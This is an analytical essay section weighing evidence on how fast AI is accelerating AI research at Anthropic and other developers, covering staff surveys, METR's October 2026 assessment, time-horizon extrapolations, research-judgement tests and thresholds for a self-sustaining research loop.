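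Anthropic has also surveyed its staff, and in March 2026 the median respondent said Claude made them four times as productive. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier risk report, considered such surveys weak evidence because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. People are also bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In METR's 2025 trial, open-source programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

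Speeding up researchers doesn't speed up progress proportionally, because experiments still need chips. Estimates of the researcher speedup needed to double the pace of progress differ by more than a factor of ten. Kwa used a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which progress depends on labour to the power of 0.55, which implies a speedup of about 3.5. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of 5, and 8 for a model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Anthropic wrote that it would take roughly ten times the fourfold gain it observed, or about 40. The last column of the table gives the power of labour that each estimate implies.

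| Estimate | Speed-up of researchers that doubles progress | Implied power of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa, with Greenblatt's formula | 3.5 times | 0.55 |
| Redwood Research | 5 times | 0.43 |
| AI Futures Project's model | 8 times | 0.33 |
| Anthropic | About 40 times | 0.19 |
| *Situational Awareness* (implied) | 64 times | 0.17 |

Anthropic's figure is close to the sixth root that follows from Aschenbrenner's numbers. Redwood Research considers the figure far too pessimistic. That criticism is probably right for modest speed-ups, because a company whose researchers all worked 40 times as fast would waste far less of its computing power.

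Greenblatt's formula converts Kwa's 2.83 into an overall research speed-up of 1.77. According to the same securities filing, daily code per engineer had reached more than 45 times the 2024 level by the third quarter of 2026. Kwa's method converts that to 6.7, and Greenblatt's formula then gives an overall research speed-up of 2.9. Anthropic's research is unlikely to have sped up that much in one quarter, so lines of code have probably lost most of their value as a measure.

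### METR's measurement of the pace

Another approach is to measure the models the research produces. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic with access to internal test results, computing records, staffing data and about 15 employees. In their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025.

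The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. One explanation is that the tests underrated Anthropic's earlier models, making its recent rise look steeper than it was. Another is that other developers tune their models more closely to the tests.

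METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing over the next year. Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative to keep it from other developers. Anthropic's private estimate was just below a doubling. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

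Progress can also accelerate for reasons that have little to do with automated research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. AI was then doing very little of their research. METR's baseline starts just before that change, so the doubling it measured is in addition to the earlier acceleration. But a new training method could cause another such jump, and researchers could distinguish that from the effect of automated research only with the kind of inside evidence that Anthropic withheld.

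### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. Over the longer history, it doubled about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on LessWrong, gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year, and Chan and colleagues estimate about three months since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's result of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model. That is near the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks.

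Chan and colleagues extrapolate that by mid-2028 AI will be able to complete research projects lasting several months. They start from a length of 16 hours in April 2026 and count a working month as 167 hours.

| Length of task | Doubling every 3 months | Every 3.5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | February 2027 | April 2027 | April 2028 |
| Three months | July 2027 | September 2027 | March 2029 |
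| Six months | October 2027 | January 2028 | October 2029 |
| One year | January 2028 | April 2028 | May 2030 |

By OpenAI's deadline of March 2028, these trends would give horizons of about 20 months, nine months and one month. The date is reasonable if the recent trend holds but looks too early if the older one returns. The LessWrong post includes a scenario in which the doubling time lengthens to seven months again by the end of 2026.

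A model with a three-month horizon would still fail half of the three-month tasks, and someone would have to find out which ones. METR's tasks also have clear goals and a way to check success, whereas a real three-month project rarely keeps the same goal throughout, and much of the researcher's job is to notice a few weeks in that the plan was wrong. METR also needs people to do each task for comparison, which gets expensive when a task takes three months, so the measure may become unusable just as it reaches the lengths that matter for research projects.

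### Research judgement

Models already do better than experts on problems with a score to improve. Cunningham and colleagues note that recent models usually beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimization problem. But the models often fail at complex debugging. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers finish in hours or days. Those tasks are short by the standard of METR's time horizons, so their length can't be the main difficulty.

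This is compatible with the empty office hours at OpenAI because the two kinds of fault differ. A broken container or a misconfigured cluster usually produces an error message, and the agent can check its fix by running the job. A mistake in a research project may only make the model slightly worse, so the researcher has to suspect a problem before looking for it.

The evidence from Anthropic's alignment agents is similar. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) reports that the agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers. However, the agents repaired small models, and someone had already described each failure and found a way to measure it. The agents came up with good ideas but did not have to decide which problems were worth solving.

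The same month, Baig, Joren and Benton published TASTE, a test of that kind of decision. A model picks the better of two proposals for safety research, and its choice is scored against the experts' preference. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would give 46 correct answers, give or take about five, and the model got about 55, so its advantage is barely larger than luck could produce. In November Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Models had improved greatly at nearly everything else in those months, which suggests that this ability does not automatically improve with the others.

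Anthropic got a contrasting result when it compared Claude's choices with those of its researchers at points in real projects where they had to decide what to do next. Claude models released in 2025 made the better choice half the time, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. The two tests may measure different skills. People can usually tell within hours or days whether the next step in a project was right, and the records of past projects contain many examples to learn from. It may take years to find out whether a whole research proposal was a good idea, and even experts don't always agree. A company could therefore automate many of a researcher's daily decisions while people kept choosing the projects, which is close to what OpenAI describes.

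### The first stage of the 2024 schedule

Aschenbrenner's slower schedule began in 2026/27 with AI that could do most of an engineer's job, with blind spots elsewhere, and that made progress 1.5 to 2 times as fast. His description of AI's abilities fits the evidence from late 2026 very well. METR's doubling is the best available figure for the speed of progress. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, it made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

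Aschenbrenner's number covers algorithmic progress alone, while METR's index also rises when companies use more chips. At the growth rates Anthropic published in 2024, and with computing power growing as before, a speed-up of 1.8 in overall progress requires software to improve about 2.3 times as fast. That would put Anthropic a little ahead of the schedule. With METR's figure for all developers, 1.4, it would be within the range or slightly below it. By its own account in October, Google DeepMind had not yet entered the first stage.

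Automated research inside AI companies advanced faster than most forecasters expected. In a METR study of August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and experienced forecasters gave 8%. Anthropic may already be halfway to that tripling. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI system able to build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60%.

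### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

A speed-up of 1.8 does not mean that progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues, who first published their paper in July 2026, derive their threshold for that from a product of three numbers that must exceed 1:

returns to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic progress

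They set the first number at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year. The third is about 6.5, based on the relation between training compute and scores on Epoch AI's index. Algorithmic progress is measured on a natural logarithmic scale, so one unit is a factor of about 2.7. The middle number must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so it would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15%.

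Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain was 9% per point over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Studies at the start of that period had found no clear benefit from AI. If Anthropic's staff were right that they had since become four times as productive, each point multiplied their output by the sixteenth root of 4, or 1.09. To reach the threshold, they would have had to become about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point.

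The first number matters just as much. The paper uses an estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year, which covers only the first phase of training, on large amounts of text. It also cites a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that the whole process, including later training, improves tenfold a year. With that value, the returns to research are about 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold falls to about 7% per point. The staff's reported 9% would then be above the threshold, but 2% to 4% would still be below it.

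Another correction raises the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and algorithms are not keeping up, the returns to research are below 1. In a note that METR (2026) published that month, two of the co-authors called the calibration very loose and a first draft. They did not find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming.

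The 9% is also an average over 16 points, and the latest points have probably added more than the average. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.
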